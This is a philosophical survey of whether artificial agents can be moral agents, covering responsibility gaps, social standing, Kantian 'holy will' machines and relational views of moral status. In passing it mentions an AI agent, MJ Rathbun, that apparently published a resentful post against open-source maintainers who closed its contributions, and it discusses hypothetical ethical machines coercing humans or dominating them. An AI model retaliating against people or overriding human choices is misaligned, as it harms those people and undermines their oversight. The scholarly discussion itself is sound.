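Some philosophers think we should judge whether a being is a moral agent by its social standing, or the place it holds among others, rather than by its desires or feelings. They ask whether people resent what it does, listen to its excuses and hold it accountable for harm. Similarly, a licence linking each artificial agent to its owner would establish who is responsible for the agent without anyone first having to find out whether it has a mind.

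Most of this work goes back to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson asked whether people can be responsible for their actions if earlier causes determine them all. He thought both sides in that dispute had neglected how people hold one another responsible, largely through reactive attitudes such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and guilt. These attitudes are responses to the goodwill or ill will people show. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she would resent him only if he had acted out of contempt.

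An excuse usually covers a single act. If the man trod on the woman's hand because he was pushed, she stops resenting him for it, but she would still resent him if he did it deliberately tomorrow. We exempt some people more broadly, such as small children or people with severe delusions. We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards them, and think about how to treat, train or manage them. We take the participant attitude towards most adults, which means we argue with them, resent them and forgive them.

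People normally take the objective attitude to machines. A driver may swear at a car that won't start, but she doesn't expect it to apologise. On Strawson's approach, a being is responsible, roughly, if it is a fitting target of reactive attitudes. If "fitting" means only that people do react in this way, the car is responsible whenever a driver gets angry at it. If it means that the being deserves the reaction, we still need to know what makes it deserving, and we may have to ask about its mind again.

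According to Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Mark Coeckelbergh's *Virtual Moral Agency, Virtual Moral Responsibility* (2009) starts from the fact that people treat one another as moral agents based on appearances, without checking what is going on inside them. People often credit animals with a will on the same basis. Coeckelbergh called this kind of agency and responsibility virtual, and argued that people both do and should ascribe them to robots that appear and perform in the right way. He and David Gunkel have made similar arguments about which beings can be wronged.

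Coeckelbergh is right that we have only appearances to go on, but people use them to find out about other things, such as what someone intended. Suppose a woman resents her new neighbour because he never answers her greetings, and then learns that he is deaf. She drops her resentment, although he looked just as rude as a man who had heard her. Coeckelbergh could correctly reply that she has only exchanged one appearance for a fuller one, but she wanted the fuller one because she cared whether he had meant to ignore her. If it turned out that the operator had dictated MJ Rathbun's post, readers who resented the software would have the same kind of reason to stop.

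### Whether to include machines

Behdadi and Munthe thought that writers on artificial moral agents disagreed less than they believed, because they were using several different concepts of moral agency, often without explaining them. They also thought the debate gave little help to anyone who had to decide what to do with an actual machine. They therefore proposed that philosophers stop asking which conditions a moral agent must meet and ask instead how far people ought to include machines in practices where we normally assume that the participants are moral agents. They thought philosophers could discuss this without using the term "moral agent".

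The Matplotlib maintainers had made a decision of this kind when they required a human contributor who understood the code. They could decide this without a theory of intention, by asking whether machine-written code was worth the time it took to review, whether anybody would answer for a bad change, and whether newcomers would lose the easy tasks they learn from.

Behdadi and Munthe list similar considerations: how valuable the machine's task is, what harm the machine might do, and how working with it might change people's relationships with one another. Inclusion can also come in degrees. They mention Sven Nyholm's proposal that machines share agency and responsibility with the people they work with. They also compare advanced learning machines to children, whom adults hold responsible for more as they grow up. They expect hard choices because some machines, such as those used in war, may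 be useful only if they are independent enough to be dangerous.

Their new question doesn't entirely replace the old one. If a hospital found that blaming a nursing robot calmed its patients' families, the staff might still ask whether the robot deserved the blame. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether, if we ascribe responsibility wherever doing so is socially useful, we should also hold infants responsible when that would be useful. Most of us would call that unfair because of what infants are unable to understand or control. So we may have to consider a being's capacities to decide how to include it, even if we never call it a moral agent.

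They also name a demarcation problem, which resembles one in the debate about the moral status of animals. Any criterion for taking part in our practices of responsibility may exclude some people who belong there or admit machines that don't. For example, requiring participants to explain their conduct fluently would exclude a man who has lost much of his speech after a stroke but admit a chatbot. If participants must be able to feel guilt, the chatbot is probably excluded, but so are some psychopaths whom courts now hold responsible. We could require participants to be human, but we would then have to explain why being human matters.

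Behdadi and Munthe are unsure how serious this problem is, and they allow that it might be right to stop holding some people responsible. Part of the difficulty comes from looking for a single test. We can include the man who has had a stroke because his gestures and his life before the stroke give us other evidence that he understands what he does. With a chatbot, we have little evidence besides its fluency.

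### Having something to lose

Standing matters in practice because people can take it away, which lets them deter, shame and reform the person who holds it. A builder with a good reputation in a small town uses sound materials partly because she would lose customers if she didn't. If she cheats someone anyway, her neighbours' contempt shames her, and she may repay the money and work more honestly to win back their trust.

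A simple model shows how deterrence depends on it. Let $g$ be what someone gains by doing wrong, $p$ the probability that others find out, and $L$ the value of the standing she would then lose. If she cares only about these, she is deterred when

$$p \times L > g.$$

Suppose the builder would save £1,000 by using cheap materials, with a 20% chance of losing £50,000 in future work. Her expected loss is £10,000, which is more than she would save. But if she could start again under a new name for £200, she would never lose more than £200, and her expected loss would fall to £40. An artificial agent can usually start again in this way, because its operator can open a new account for almost nothing. Making new accounts expensive would deter the operator, but it would deter the software only if the software considered such losses when choosing what to do.

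Engineers could build a program that responds to threats, but it is less clear that anyone could punish it. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who can't control what such a machine chooses, or the commander, who didn't choose this target. That leaves the machine, but Sparrow thought we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and we can't punish a machine because it can't suffer. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths.

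In cases like this, known as responsibility gaps, a machine causes harm and, some argue, nobody can fairly be blamed. Some philosophers would close the gap by having a person agree to take responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe doubt that this works if the machine is a moral agent and blame belongs to whoever deserves it. A woman who offers to take the blame for her brother's crime does not make him any less guilty.

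Sparrow's requirement of suffering may be too strong. A man who is happier in prison than outside has still been punished, because the court took away his liberty. But liberty normally matters to people, and switching off a robot is a loss to the robot only if things can go better or worse for it. So even if punishment requires only a loss, a robot must have interests to be punished. Survey evidence suggests that people may still want to punish a robot that has none.

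Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) considered a legal version of the problem in *Of, for, and by the People*. The European Parliament had recently asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they caused. The three authors opposed this, warning that people could use such a robot to avoid liability themselves, leaving victims with a claim against a machine that has no money and that a court can't effectively punish. Bryson's opposition fits her wider view that ethics is a way for a society to maintain itself.

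Companies can't suffer either, yet they are legal persons. Gogoshin describes an argument by Christian List that some AI systems could be responsible in the way companies can. They would need to judge their options morally, obtain the relevant information and control which option they take. A company can make such moral judgments through an ethics committee, for instance. But a fine changes what a company does because its managers and shareholders have money or jobs to lose. If an electronic person had no such people behind it, a fine would only move money between accounts. Compulsory insurance could still compensate the victims, but they would have nobody to answer their questions.

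### Robots that keep the rules

Gogoshin nevertheless argues that a robot could be a responsible member of a moral community. She follows Strawson in taking our practices as the guide to what responsibility requires, but thinks philosophers have overestimated what those practices can detect and change.

Gogoshin gives the example of a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. This stings, so the man keeps his next promise. Gogoshin points out that breaking the first promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the sting isn't what made it wrong. Resentment therefore gives the man an extra, non-moral reason to behave well, and it may distract him from the moral one. When he turns up next time, his friend can't tell which reason he acted on.

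We pay even less attention to motives when people behave well. Someone who helps a stranger to impress bystanders usually gets the same approval as someone who cares about the stranger. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame mainly train people to conform to norms, and that in this respect we program one another. She considers acting for moral reasons, which she calls moral autonomy, a higher achievement. She would like more people to reach it, but thinks it can't be a condition of membership because our practices can neither produce nor detect it. They require only the capacity to conform reliably to moral norms.

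A robot with this capacity would qualify. Gogoshin is fairly optimistic that engineers can build one, but she does not claim to know. She does not think that being programmed to behave well would disqualify it. She cites Susan Wolf's argument that a person incapable of cruelty deserves praise for her kindness even though she could not have acted otherwise.

Our practices can depend on motives even though nobody can observe a motive directly. A jury has to decide whether a defendant meant to kill. And if the friend learned that the man had stayed in the bar to help someone who had collapsed, the friend's resentment would disappear, even though the man had broken the same promise. Gogoshin accepts that we ask about motives after a wrong, but she thinks the answers are unreliable and mainly affect punishment. The friend's case suggests that they affect resentment too.

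Her standard also has an odd result for people who behave badly. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, even though others treat them as responsible. A man who commits fraud once would then be responsible for it, while a man who commits fraud every week might not be. We could say that the second man could stop but chooses not to, but this raises again the question of what happens inside him.

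Gogoshin concedes that robots could not do everything we expect of someone we blame. They can't feel guilty, and blaming them might create a "blame vacuum", in which the blame reaches nobody who can take it in. John Danaher describes a related "retribution gap", in which people want somebody to suffer for a harm but no one is a suitable target. In either case, people may turn on a human scapegoat.

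She replies that being responsible is different from being someone it makes sense to blame. She also regards the wish for revenge as morally suspect and would not build robots to satisfy it. Robots could meet other demands, because designers could make them learn from people's disapproval, and robots could make amends by doing repair work too dangerous for people. For the remaining demands, she proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would support victims and help wrongdoers put things right. She thinks we already need these for people who can't give their victims a satisfactory response, for example because of addiction or mental disorder. She admits that without public agreement on what robots are for, the blame vacuum could still cause serious trouble.

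A robot that changes its behaviour in response to disapproval would have reformed in a useful sense. But training a being until it behaves fits what Strawson called the objective attitude, which we take towards those who are not full participants. Gogoshin can reply that we train adults in much the same way, but this would include robots largely by lowering our view of what happens between people. Someone who thinks that we also give one another reasons when we blame will not accept this.

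### Giving and asking for reasons

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom based an account of language on the exchange of reasons. When an engineer says that a bridge is safe, she undertakes a commitment. Others may ask for her reasons and hold her to what follows from her claim, such as that a loaded lorry can cross. They also judge whether she is entitled to make the claim, and if her calculations turn out to be careless, they stop taking her word. Brandom uses the term "scorekeeping" for keeping track of these commitments and entitlements. The engineer can therefore lose her standing as a speaker, much as the builder can lose standing as a trader.

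Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses this account to deny that language models have such a standing. He gives three conditions that make human conversation with a model one-sided:

- Only the people decide whether an output is correct.
- Only the people bear the consequences of relying on it.
- The output counts for something only if a person takes it up.

If a model generates the sentence "the bridge is safe" and an engineer signs a report that contains it, only the engineer has undertaken the commitment. Fenoglio holds that greater capability can't change this, because standing is a position and not an ability, just as being good at weighing evidence doesn't make someone a juror. For the same reason, he is not persuaded by experiments in which models report on their own internal states with some success. To have standing, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction,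 and must bear the loss when others withdraw its entitlements.

This fits part of the Matplotlib affair. The comment disputing the deployer's responsibility looked like a reason, and Shambaugh judged it confused. On Fenoglio's account, only Shambaugh was keeping score. The maintainers could close the software's requests, but it is doubtful that the software lost anything as a result.

Models now correct people too, for example by finding mistakes in their code. Fenoglio would answer this objection by saying that a model's correction counts only once a person accepts it. A junior engineer's correction may also have no effect until her manager accepts it, but he owes her an answer and she can complain if he ignores her, whereas nobody currently owes a model an answer.

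That difference depends on how people treat models, though, and people could change it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position of this kind. He rules out only that a model could acquire it on its own, by performing better. But a child can't acquire it on her own either. Her parents ask why she hit her brother long before she can give a proper answer, and she learns to give one partly because they keep asking. Fenoglio's argument therefore describes the current standing of language models and gives us no reason to think it must be permanent.

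His claim about groups of models is harder to accept. Researchers have observed conventions emerging among models that interact with one another, and Fenoglio says these count as norms only if humans take them up. But if such models demanded reasons from one another and excluded those that broke the conventions, he would have to show that they only appeared to hold one another to account. He couldn't do that just by pointing out that no human was involved, since we don't think the rules of a remote village become norms only when outsiders notice them.

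Battaglia (2026), in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*, is more open to including machines. She thinks Strawson's participant attitude could in principle be rebuilt so that it no longer depends on shared human characteristics. She asks whether language models could be appropriate targets of praise and blame, setting aside whether they are conscious. But she also points to what she calls the reflective dimension of the participant attitude, the ability to direct resentment or guilt at one's own conduct.

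Guilt seems to be a feeling, so it may not be possible to set consciousness aside for long. Battaglia regards moral emotions as essential to a relational account of responsibility and criticises both Kantian ethics and the European approach to AI ethics for giving them no proper place. A functionalist could describe guilt as a disposition to criticise one's own act, make amends and avoid repeating it, but a critic would reply, as with compassion, that this leaves out the feeling.

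### Capacities and practices together

In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) tries to combine social standing with the older question of what an agent is like. He distinguishes capacities-first views, on which a being is a moral agent if it has capacities such as rationality, autonomy or consciousness, from practice-first views, which start from people's expectations and demands in a particular setting. A capacities-first view gives a general rule for teenagers, animals or robots. A practice-first view fits everyday life better, since we expect things of a close friend that would be odd to expect of a stranger.

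The two approaches mostly agree about adult humans but can disagree about machines. People may treat an artificial companion as a moral agent even though it has none of the relevant capacities. They have also made the opposite mistake, refusing to recognise other human beings as moral agents when they plainly had those capacities. Stenseke gives slavery and misogyny as examples.

Stenseke argues that capacities and practices construct each other over the history of the species and its cultures, during each person's upbringing, and in daily encounters. For example, a child learns to give reasons because adults ask her for them, and they then expect more of her. When she questions one of their rules, they may defend or revise it. Stenseke therefore regards the two as sides of one whole and thinks it is a mistake to treat either as the foundation.

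People who were unfairly excluded are a hard test for the view that moral agency is a social standing. In 1855 a Missouri court tried Celia, an enslaved woman of about 19, for killing the owner who had repeatedly raped her. State law made it a crime to force "any woman" into sex, and her lawyers argued that she had been entitled to resist. The judge refused to let the jury consider this argument, and she was hanged. The court had no doubt that Celia could do wrong, but it denied her the standing to make a claim against her owner and have others treat it as a reason.

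If moral agency were only the standing that others grant, Celia would have had only as much of it as the court allowed her, which seems plainly wrong. We think the court should have heard her reasons because she had them and could give them. A defender of the practice-first view might reply that she had full standing elsewhere, among other enslaved people. Perhaps she did, but her agency can't have depended on it. She could still have kept a promise or betrayed a trust if her owner had held her on a remote farm where nobody listened to her.

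Stenseke can explain part of this, since Celia would have acquired her capacities by growing up among people who asked things of her and answered her. But a person who learned to speak from others doesn't lose her language when they stop listening. Capacities and practices may construct each other while an agent is developing, but once she has the capacities, others can only recognise them or fail to. Capacities therefore take priority over practices, at least in deciding who is a moral agent at a given time, and Stenseke's account is meant to avoid this.

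By the same reasoning, people could not turn a program that lacked the capacities into a moral agent by agreeing to blame it, though their practices might help a later program develop those capacities. A program that had them would be a moral agent even if everyone treated it as a tool. Stenseke thinks that dealings between people and machines are not yet stable or regular enough to support general norms like those between people. He also suggests that machines might one day have a new kind of relationship with us, which we need not judge by how closely it resembles human relationships.

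## The objection that extension reproduces human egoism, 2012 to 2025

Stenseke suggests that machines might relate to us in a new way, whereas most accounts of artificial moral agency start from an adult human and ask how much of that person a machine would have to copy. Some critics see egoism in using humans as the model, but their charge covers three separate claims. The first is that human morality restrains selfish desire, so a machine that was moral in our sense would need selfish desires to restrain. The second is that people want to make such machines because it flatters them. The third is that if we count machines as moral agents because they are like us, we keep ourselves as the standard. Each claim needs its own test, because an engineer could build a selfless machine out of vanity or a selfish one purely for science.

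### Whether a moral machine needs selfish desires

The claim about design is plausible at first because much of everyday morality is restraint. People queue when they would like to push in, and pay taxes with money they would like to keep. Kant's examples in the *Groundwork* also tend to set duty against desire. In one, a man is so overcome by his own sorrows that he no longer cares about anyone else's, but he helps a stranger because he ought to. This example could hardly apply to a machine that had no desire to do anything else.

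But Kant thought a being could be moral without having to struggle against temptation. In the same book he contrasts the human will with a holy will, such as God's. Human desires can conflict with the moral law, which is why people experience it as an "ought". A holy will has no such desires and always wills what the law requires. Kant still regarded it as free, because he thought freedom meant being governed by one's own reason, which doesn't require the ability to choose badly.

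Rosas (2012), in *The Holy Will of Ethical Machines*, applied this contrast to machines. He assumed that engineers would one day build a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, and asked whether this would be good for the machine and for us. He thought natural selection had left people with real moral feelings but also a temptation to cheat in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. He drew on the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued in 1971 that where some cheating is advantageous, evolution will favour minds that regulate both their altruism and their cheating. Engineers don't have to copy this temptation, and Rosas saw no reason to build it into a machine, which would resemble a holy will without it.

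If Rosas is right, the claim about design is false, because selfishness is the main obstacle to human morality and not one of its ingredients. Much of his paper answers Tonkens, who had argued that a Kantian machine would not be free. Rosas replied to three of his reasons:

- Tonkens thought a programmed machine can't do otherwise. Rosas took the compatibilist view, and added that the freedom that matters morally is political. An agent lacks it if it can't recognise its own interests, or can't defend them when others make the rules.
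- Tonkens thought the machine would only serve human ends. Rosas answered that people also choose among possibilities they didn't create, and that a machine could learn several professions and take up whichever one society needed most.
- Tonkens thought a machine that can't act immorally isn't free. Rosas pointed out that Kant's God can't act immorally either.

The reply about God is sound as a reading of Kant, but the other two replies are hard to reconcile. If the machine takes whatever job is in demand and has no preferences, it is unclear which interests it would defend. If it does have interests, such as not being scrapped, they may conflict with morality, and it might then be tempted. So Rosas needs a being that cares enough about its interests to argue for them but never enough to cheat for them. Some people come close, such as a union negotiator who may bargain hard for her own wages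 and never consider lying to get them. But engineers would have to build that combination deliberately, because just leaving out the traits humans evolved wouldn't produce it.

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) said she disagreed with Rosas because Rosas believed that morality must be rooted in structures of social dominance. Rosas's paper doesn't support this reading. Rosas discusses cheating and cooperation, not rank, and argues that a machine could be moral without the motives that evolution gave us. Rosas comes closest to discussing dominance when describing a possible outcome in which machines govern people for their own good. Bryson thinks designers can leave out the distress that evolved animals feel when subjugated, so she and Rosas are closer than she suggests on what machines must inherit from evolution.

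### What selfless machines might do to us

Rosas expected trouble because the machines would be better than we are. He gave the example of a robot that works as a clown at children's parties until nobody wants clowns any more. Tonkens had feared that a machine confined to one task might find its own existence abhorrent and even destroy itself. Rosas thought the clown would more likely ask to learn another trade. If people refused, it would conclude that they were irrational or immoral.

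He was more worried about what such machines would think of the way we handle climate change. A simple model shows where selfishness comes in. Suppose ten countries each decide whether to spend 3 units on cleaner energy, and each country's spending produces 10 units of benefit that all ten share equally. A country that spends gets back only 1 unit from its own spending, so it loses 2. But if all ten spend, each receives 10 and ends up 7 ahead. Let $n$ be the number of countries, $c$ the cost, $b$ the total benefit, and $w$ the weight that a country gives to others' benefit compared with its own. The country will spend when

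$$\frac{b}{n} + w\left(b - \frac{b}{n}\right) > c.$$

The left side is 1 for a wholly selfish country ($w = 0$), which doesn't spend, and 10 for a wholly impartial one ($w = 1$), which does. Any $w$ above 2/9 is enough, so a country will spend if it cares about the others a little more than a fifth as much as it cares about itself. In this example, the problem requires much less than a holy will.

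Rosas thought ethical machines would easily make the cooperative choice and would notice that people don't. They might decide that leaving such choices to us is too risky and intervene, especially if their moral principles, like most of ours, allow some coercion for important goals. Designers could try to stop the machines from judging people at all, but Rosas thought this would be technically difficult and would create the abhorrent creature Tonkens feared, a rational being that can't follow its own reasoning to its conclusion.

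Rosas later argued that an artificial agent's moral freedom should never be absolute, and that the agent shouldn't be able to step outside moral thinking for self-interested reasons, as people do. His argument appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which presents the separate views of several researchers. Susan and Michael Anderson, who had built JEREMY and MEDETHEX, go further in the same article. They don't want machines to be capable of acting unethically at all, and they want the designers and builders to be blamed for any harm. They also doubt that a machine has to feel anything to behave well, since people's feelings often lead them to do wrong. In their view, a robot has to recognise the feelings of the people around it without having any itself.

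However, freedom from temptation doesn't make something a moral agent. In *Is Perfect AI Angelic?*, Bojanowski considers the idea that self-driving cars may look like Kant's perfectly rational agent because selfish interests don't distract them. But a lift has no selfish interests either, and it isn't a perfectly rational agent. Such an agent, which Kant calls a holy will, understands the moral law and wills what it requires. A car's indifference to its own advantage is no evidence that it understands anything. Rosas avoided this mistake by assuming from the start that his machines could reason morally. He argues that a moral agent doesn't need selfish desires, but he keeps the other requirements.

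He also assumed that designers would choose the machine's motives, and had in mind a program based on a philosophical reconstruction of everyday moral thinking. MJ Rathbun came about differently. Its post read like the work of someone with wounded pride, a manner that a model can pick up from human writing. Engineers therefore can't assume that a system won't act selfishly just because they never designed it to.

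### Arvan's trilemma

In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) doubts that anyone can remove human faults so completely. He uses "artificial moral agent" for machines designed to act morally, and leaves open which of them would really be agents. He describes three ways of building one and argues that each is dangerous.

An *inhuman* agent learns or follows moral rules without understanding them as we do. Arvan's main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it infers from how people behave. Russell would have the machine ignore people's preferences that others suffer, but Arvan asks how it would identify them. If programmers define causing suffering by outward signs of distress, such as screaming and weeping, the definition leaves out something people recognise,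 which is that some suffering is justified. The machine might then side with a badly behaved child against the parents who send him to his room. In 1944 it might have tried to stop the Allied landings in Normandy.

A *better-human* agent understands morality roughly as we do but lacks faults such as selfishness and weakness of will. Rosas's machines would be agents of this kind. Arvan fears that removing one fault could magnify another and produce a zealot. He gives the example of Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*, who kills half of all living things so that life can be sustained in the long run. Thanos dismisses objections to his plan as selfish partiality towards those now alive. Arvan thinks Thanos has too much conscience. People also disagree about how impartial a good person should be, so they might disagree about whether such a machine was a saint or a fanatic.

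A *human-like* agent shares our moral psychology and might learn right and wrong as children do. It would therefore probably be selfish too, and it might be far more capable than any of us. It would also plausibly be a person, with interests and a claim to freedom. This creates what Arvan calls the New Control Problem, which is how to ensure that neither humans nor machines dominate the other. Following David Hume and John Rawls, he thinks that justice is realistic only between parties with roughly equal power. Much stronger machines would be tempted to abuse their strength, and he expects that we would abuse the power to turn them off if we kept it.

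Thanos is a poor example of what happens when selfishness disappears, because his mistake is to think that only the total benefit matters. A woman who objects to being killed isn't being selfish in any sense that a moral agent ought to correct, and a stranger who objects on her behalf isn't being selfish at all. In the ten-country model, setting $w$ to 1 counts everyone's benefit equally, but it doesn't settle what an agent may do to people to increase the total. A nurse might gladly give a kidney to a stranger and still refuse to take one from an unwilling patient.

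Arvan makes a stronger case that it is hard to decide what to remove. Most people blame a manager who gives his nephew a job, but not a father who reads to his own children before anyone else's. Engineers who wanted to remove selfishness but keep acceptable partiality would have to distinguish the two in many disputed cases. This makes a selfless moral agent hard to design, but it doesn't show that a moral agent has to be selfish.

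Arvan's own theory of human morality gives better support to the claim about design. He holds that moral thinking grows out of prudence. People care about their long-term interests, can't be sure what will happen to them, and dislike unfair treatment, so they have reason to commit themselves to fair rules. A being without interests could not reach morality in this way, much as it could not be a party to a contractarian's agreement. But people can be prudent without being selfish, for example when they save for old age. The theory is also about how human beings become moral, and another kind of being might become moral in a different way.

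### Vanity as a motive

Bryson considers who would gain and who would lose if people made machines moral agents or patients. For human beings, she writes, the main advantage seems to be that it "feeds our ego" to build things to which we owe moral status. She allows that there may be other benefits in the long run, such as a simpler way of controlling very complex intelligence. She also warns that sellers and operators could escape responsibility. Customers might spend money on a robot instead of on children or parents who need it, and citizens might blame a robot instead of a politician for needless deaths in a war. Her broader argument is about how such machines would affect a society.

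She gives no evidence about anyone's motives, and people who work on such machines describe theirs differently. A 2018 article by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins criticised six reasons for making artificial moral agents, which included preventing harm, earning public trust and understanding human morality better, but not vanity. Poulsen, who replied to the article with colleagues, wants care robots that can adapt to what each patient values, because there are too few human carers. Alan Winfield, another contributor to the reply, regards the work as science. He wants to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and is sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

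Researchers don't always know their own motives and have an interest in presenting their work well, but most of them are describing a different project from the one Bryson criticised. The Andersons want robots that behave ethically without being full ethical agents, and nobody could feel proud of owing moral consideration to a machine that they don't think has moral status. Bryson's remark applies better to people who want to create machines with interests of their own. Another contributor, Erica Neely, expects researchers to do this out of curiosity about the mind, whether or not it is a good idea, though outsiders would find it hard to tell that curiosity from vanity.

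A moral agent would probably not flatter us, either. The machines that Rosas imagined would think badly of us for our farming and climate policy. People may be vain about creating something that surpasses them, but they usually enjoy it less when it criticises them. Vanity might also lead someone to refuse to recognise any other moral agent, since, as Bryson notes, people have long taken morality as a sign of human uniqueness, and even of divinity.

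A bad motive for making something doesn't show what the thing is. If a man has a son only out of vanity, to carry on his name, the boy will still grow up able to keep or break a promise. The motive matters more before anyone builds the machine, because vanity is a poor reason to take on new obligations. It also matters when the builder claims success, since we should trust him less if he badly wants it to be true. Blaming a machine can be self-serving too, and psychologists have tested this in experiments.

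### The human self as the standard

In *The Machine Question* (2012) and *Robot Rights* (2018), the American philosopher David Gunkel argued that the usual way of deciding who can be wronged makes human beings the measure of everyone else. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set out that method as an inference. If a property such as consciousness is enough for moral status, and a given being has that property, then the being has moral status. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, explains Gunkel's complaint that human beings choose the property, generally one they know from themselves, and then decide who else has it. They are "both judge and jury", and other beings gain moral status only by resembling those who already have it.

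Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that Western philosophy keeps turning other people into versions of the self. If I understand a stranger only by comparing him with myself, I miss whatever in him is unlike me. For Levinas, ethics begins before any comparison, when I meet the other person face to face. His face demands at the very least that I not kill him, and I am answerable to that demand before I have worked out what he is. Levinas meant human faces, but Gunkel deliberately goes further and writes that "anything might take on a face", including an animal or a robot.

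On the relational account that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh defend, a being's moral status therefore depends on how we meet it and respond to it. We look for its properties afterwards, to justify our response. Barrow describes soldiers who held a funeral for a military robot called Boomer and gave it two medals. They did this because of what they had been through with Boomer, not because they had found that it was conscious, and they would not have done the same for every robot of that model.

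Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argues that this account is itself centred on human beings. He draws on environmental ethics to distinguish two kinds of anthropocentrism. In the first, only human beings matter morally, or they matter far more than anything else. In the second, other things may matter too, but only because human beings value them. Sætra thinks relational theorists reject the first kind but keep the second, since they base a robot's status on how people perceive and treat it. The relation runs in one direction, because nothing that happens inside the robot affects its status.

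Sætra also thinks the relational account reintroduces properties. If a man grows fond of his Paro, a robotic seal, perhaps only that one has a claim on him. Or perhaps every Paro has a claim, because people can grow fond of any of them. But then the claim rests on something all Paros have in common, which is the approach Gunkel wanted to replace. People also become attached to almost anything. In the film *Cast Away* a stranded man befriends a volleyball, and many children love a particular blanket. The relational account doesn't provide a way to decide which of these attachments count.

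Barrow agrees that humans remain the sole judges of moral status, because they assess each relationship case by case. He adds that the account gives too little guidance. Suppose a family is fond of its household robot, and a stranger with no connection to either kicks the robot. If the robot's status comes from the family's relationship with it, it is hard to explain why the stranger should care.

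In their restatement, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer some of this. They say they never meant to discard properties, only to put them after the moral response. They also deny that any response is acceptable. Once a community treats a being as having moral status, this becomes a social fact that no individual can change at will, and the community has to maintain its standards together. So the stranger would be breaking a shared norm even if he had never seen the robot before. This helps against Barrow, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a bad shared norm, such as the one held by the court that tried Celia. A relational theorist might say that her face made a demand on the jurors, but they sat in the same room with her and hanged her anyway. To say that they responded wrongly, we need to know something about her that was true regardless of how they responded.

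The two philosophers also argue that nobody can know what a being is in itself, only how it appears to us. If this limit made a theory human-centred, every theory would be, since humans have to apply them all. An astronomer has only human eyes and instruments, but she doesn't have to put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Similarly, humans can judge moral status without making themselves the standard for it. This fairly defends Gunkel against part of Barrow's criticism, but it also defends the people Gunkel criticises. Someone who holds that every being capable of suffering matters is judging as a human, by a standard that bats can meet. On Barrow's reading, the relational account builds humans into the standard itself, because a being with no relationship to any human has no moral status, however much it suffers. On this point Sætra and Barrow seem right.

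### From patients to agents

Gunkel's argument is about moral patients, and its best insight depends on that. A being can have a claim on us without understanding or doing anything. A driver who sees someone lying in the road should stop at once, before she knows what sort of mind he has. If he turns out to be a shop dummy, she has lost five minutes. But blaming the dummy for lying there would be a different kind of mistake, since it could not have acted otherwise and cannot answer for itself.

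Levinas can't supply the missing step, because he was describing what I owe the other person, whether or not that person owes me anything. Sætra explicitly requires that an entity given a duty to consider others' claims have at least a semblance of the sensory and cognitive capacities to do so. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't extend their argument to artificial agents here either. When they turn from moral patients to moral agents, they call the agents "us", meaning human beings. Coeckelbergh's earlier idea of virtual responsibility does apply to robots as agents, but it needs its own defence, because an argument about who can be wronged doesn't support it.

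Requiring moral agents to resemble us in some respects, then, need not be vanity. Airline pilots all resemble one another in being able to read the instruments, because the job requires it. Similarly, a being we hold responsible must be able to recognise that it is harming someone and change its behaviour for that reason. For any further trait, we can ask whether responsibility depends on it or whether we require it only because we happen to have it. Fear of death seems to be a trait we would require only because we have it, and so does selfish desire, if Rosas is right. Véliz and Semler would disagree about whether responsibility depends on feeling.

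By contrast, the philosopher Gudmunsen argues that artificial moral agents could make human ethical theories more objective. One way to develop this idea is to compare humans with a second kind of agent. We have only tested our theories on humans, so we can't easily tell which parts reflect morality and which reflect us. Most people think that parents may favour their own children. If machines without children agreed after considering the matter, this would be some evidence that the view isn't only a bias of parents. If they saw no reason to make wrongdoers suffer except to prevent further wrongs, we might become more suspicious of our own wish for revenge, though we would still have to consider whether the machines had overlooked something.

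Comparing machines' moral views with ours would be of little use if the machines had taken their views from us. When MEDETHEX's answers match those of the ethicists who trained it, the match doesn't independently confirm that the ethicists were right, and the same worry applies to a model trained on human writing. In a published discussion of machine ethics, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues describe the aim of creating ethical agents that are not based on "imperfect" human behaviour or on human-centred values. Machines that worked out rules for dealing with one another, without any human examples, would come closer to this aim. But the less their rules resembled ours, the harder it would be to tell whether the machines had discovered something about morality or were doing something else.

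## The objection that extension misdescribes social dynamics, 2014 to 2026

Anyone who calls a machine a moral agent implies that it is one of the parties who shape conduct and maintain norms in a society. Several writers think this is false. Suppose a driver gets a parking fine because a camera recorded his number plate. The council made the rule, a company sold the council the camera, and a clerk will decide his appeal. If the driver blames the camera, he overlooks the people who could change the rule or cancel the fine.

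Johnson similarly warned in 2006 that people who regard computers as independent agents lose sight of those who build and use them. Later writers developed this warning into accounts of how societies keep order, and some of these writers rely much less than Johnson did on claims about the internal states machines lack.

### Ethics as behaviour that maintains a society

Bryson treats ethics as the behaviour that maintains a society, and thinks it has evolved together with our species and our institutions. On this view, people have to choose a place for robots in society rather than discover the correct one, because they make both the robots and the norms. In choosing, they should consider what kind of society would result.

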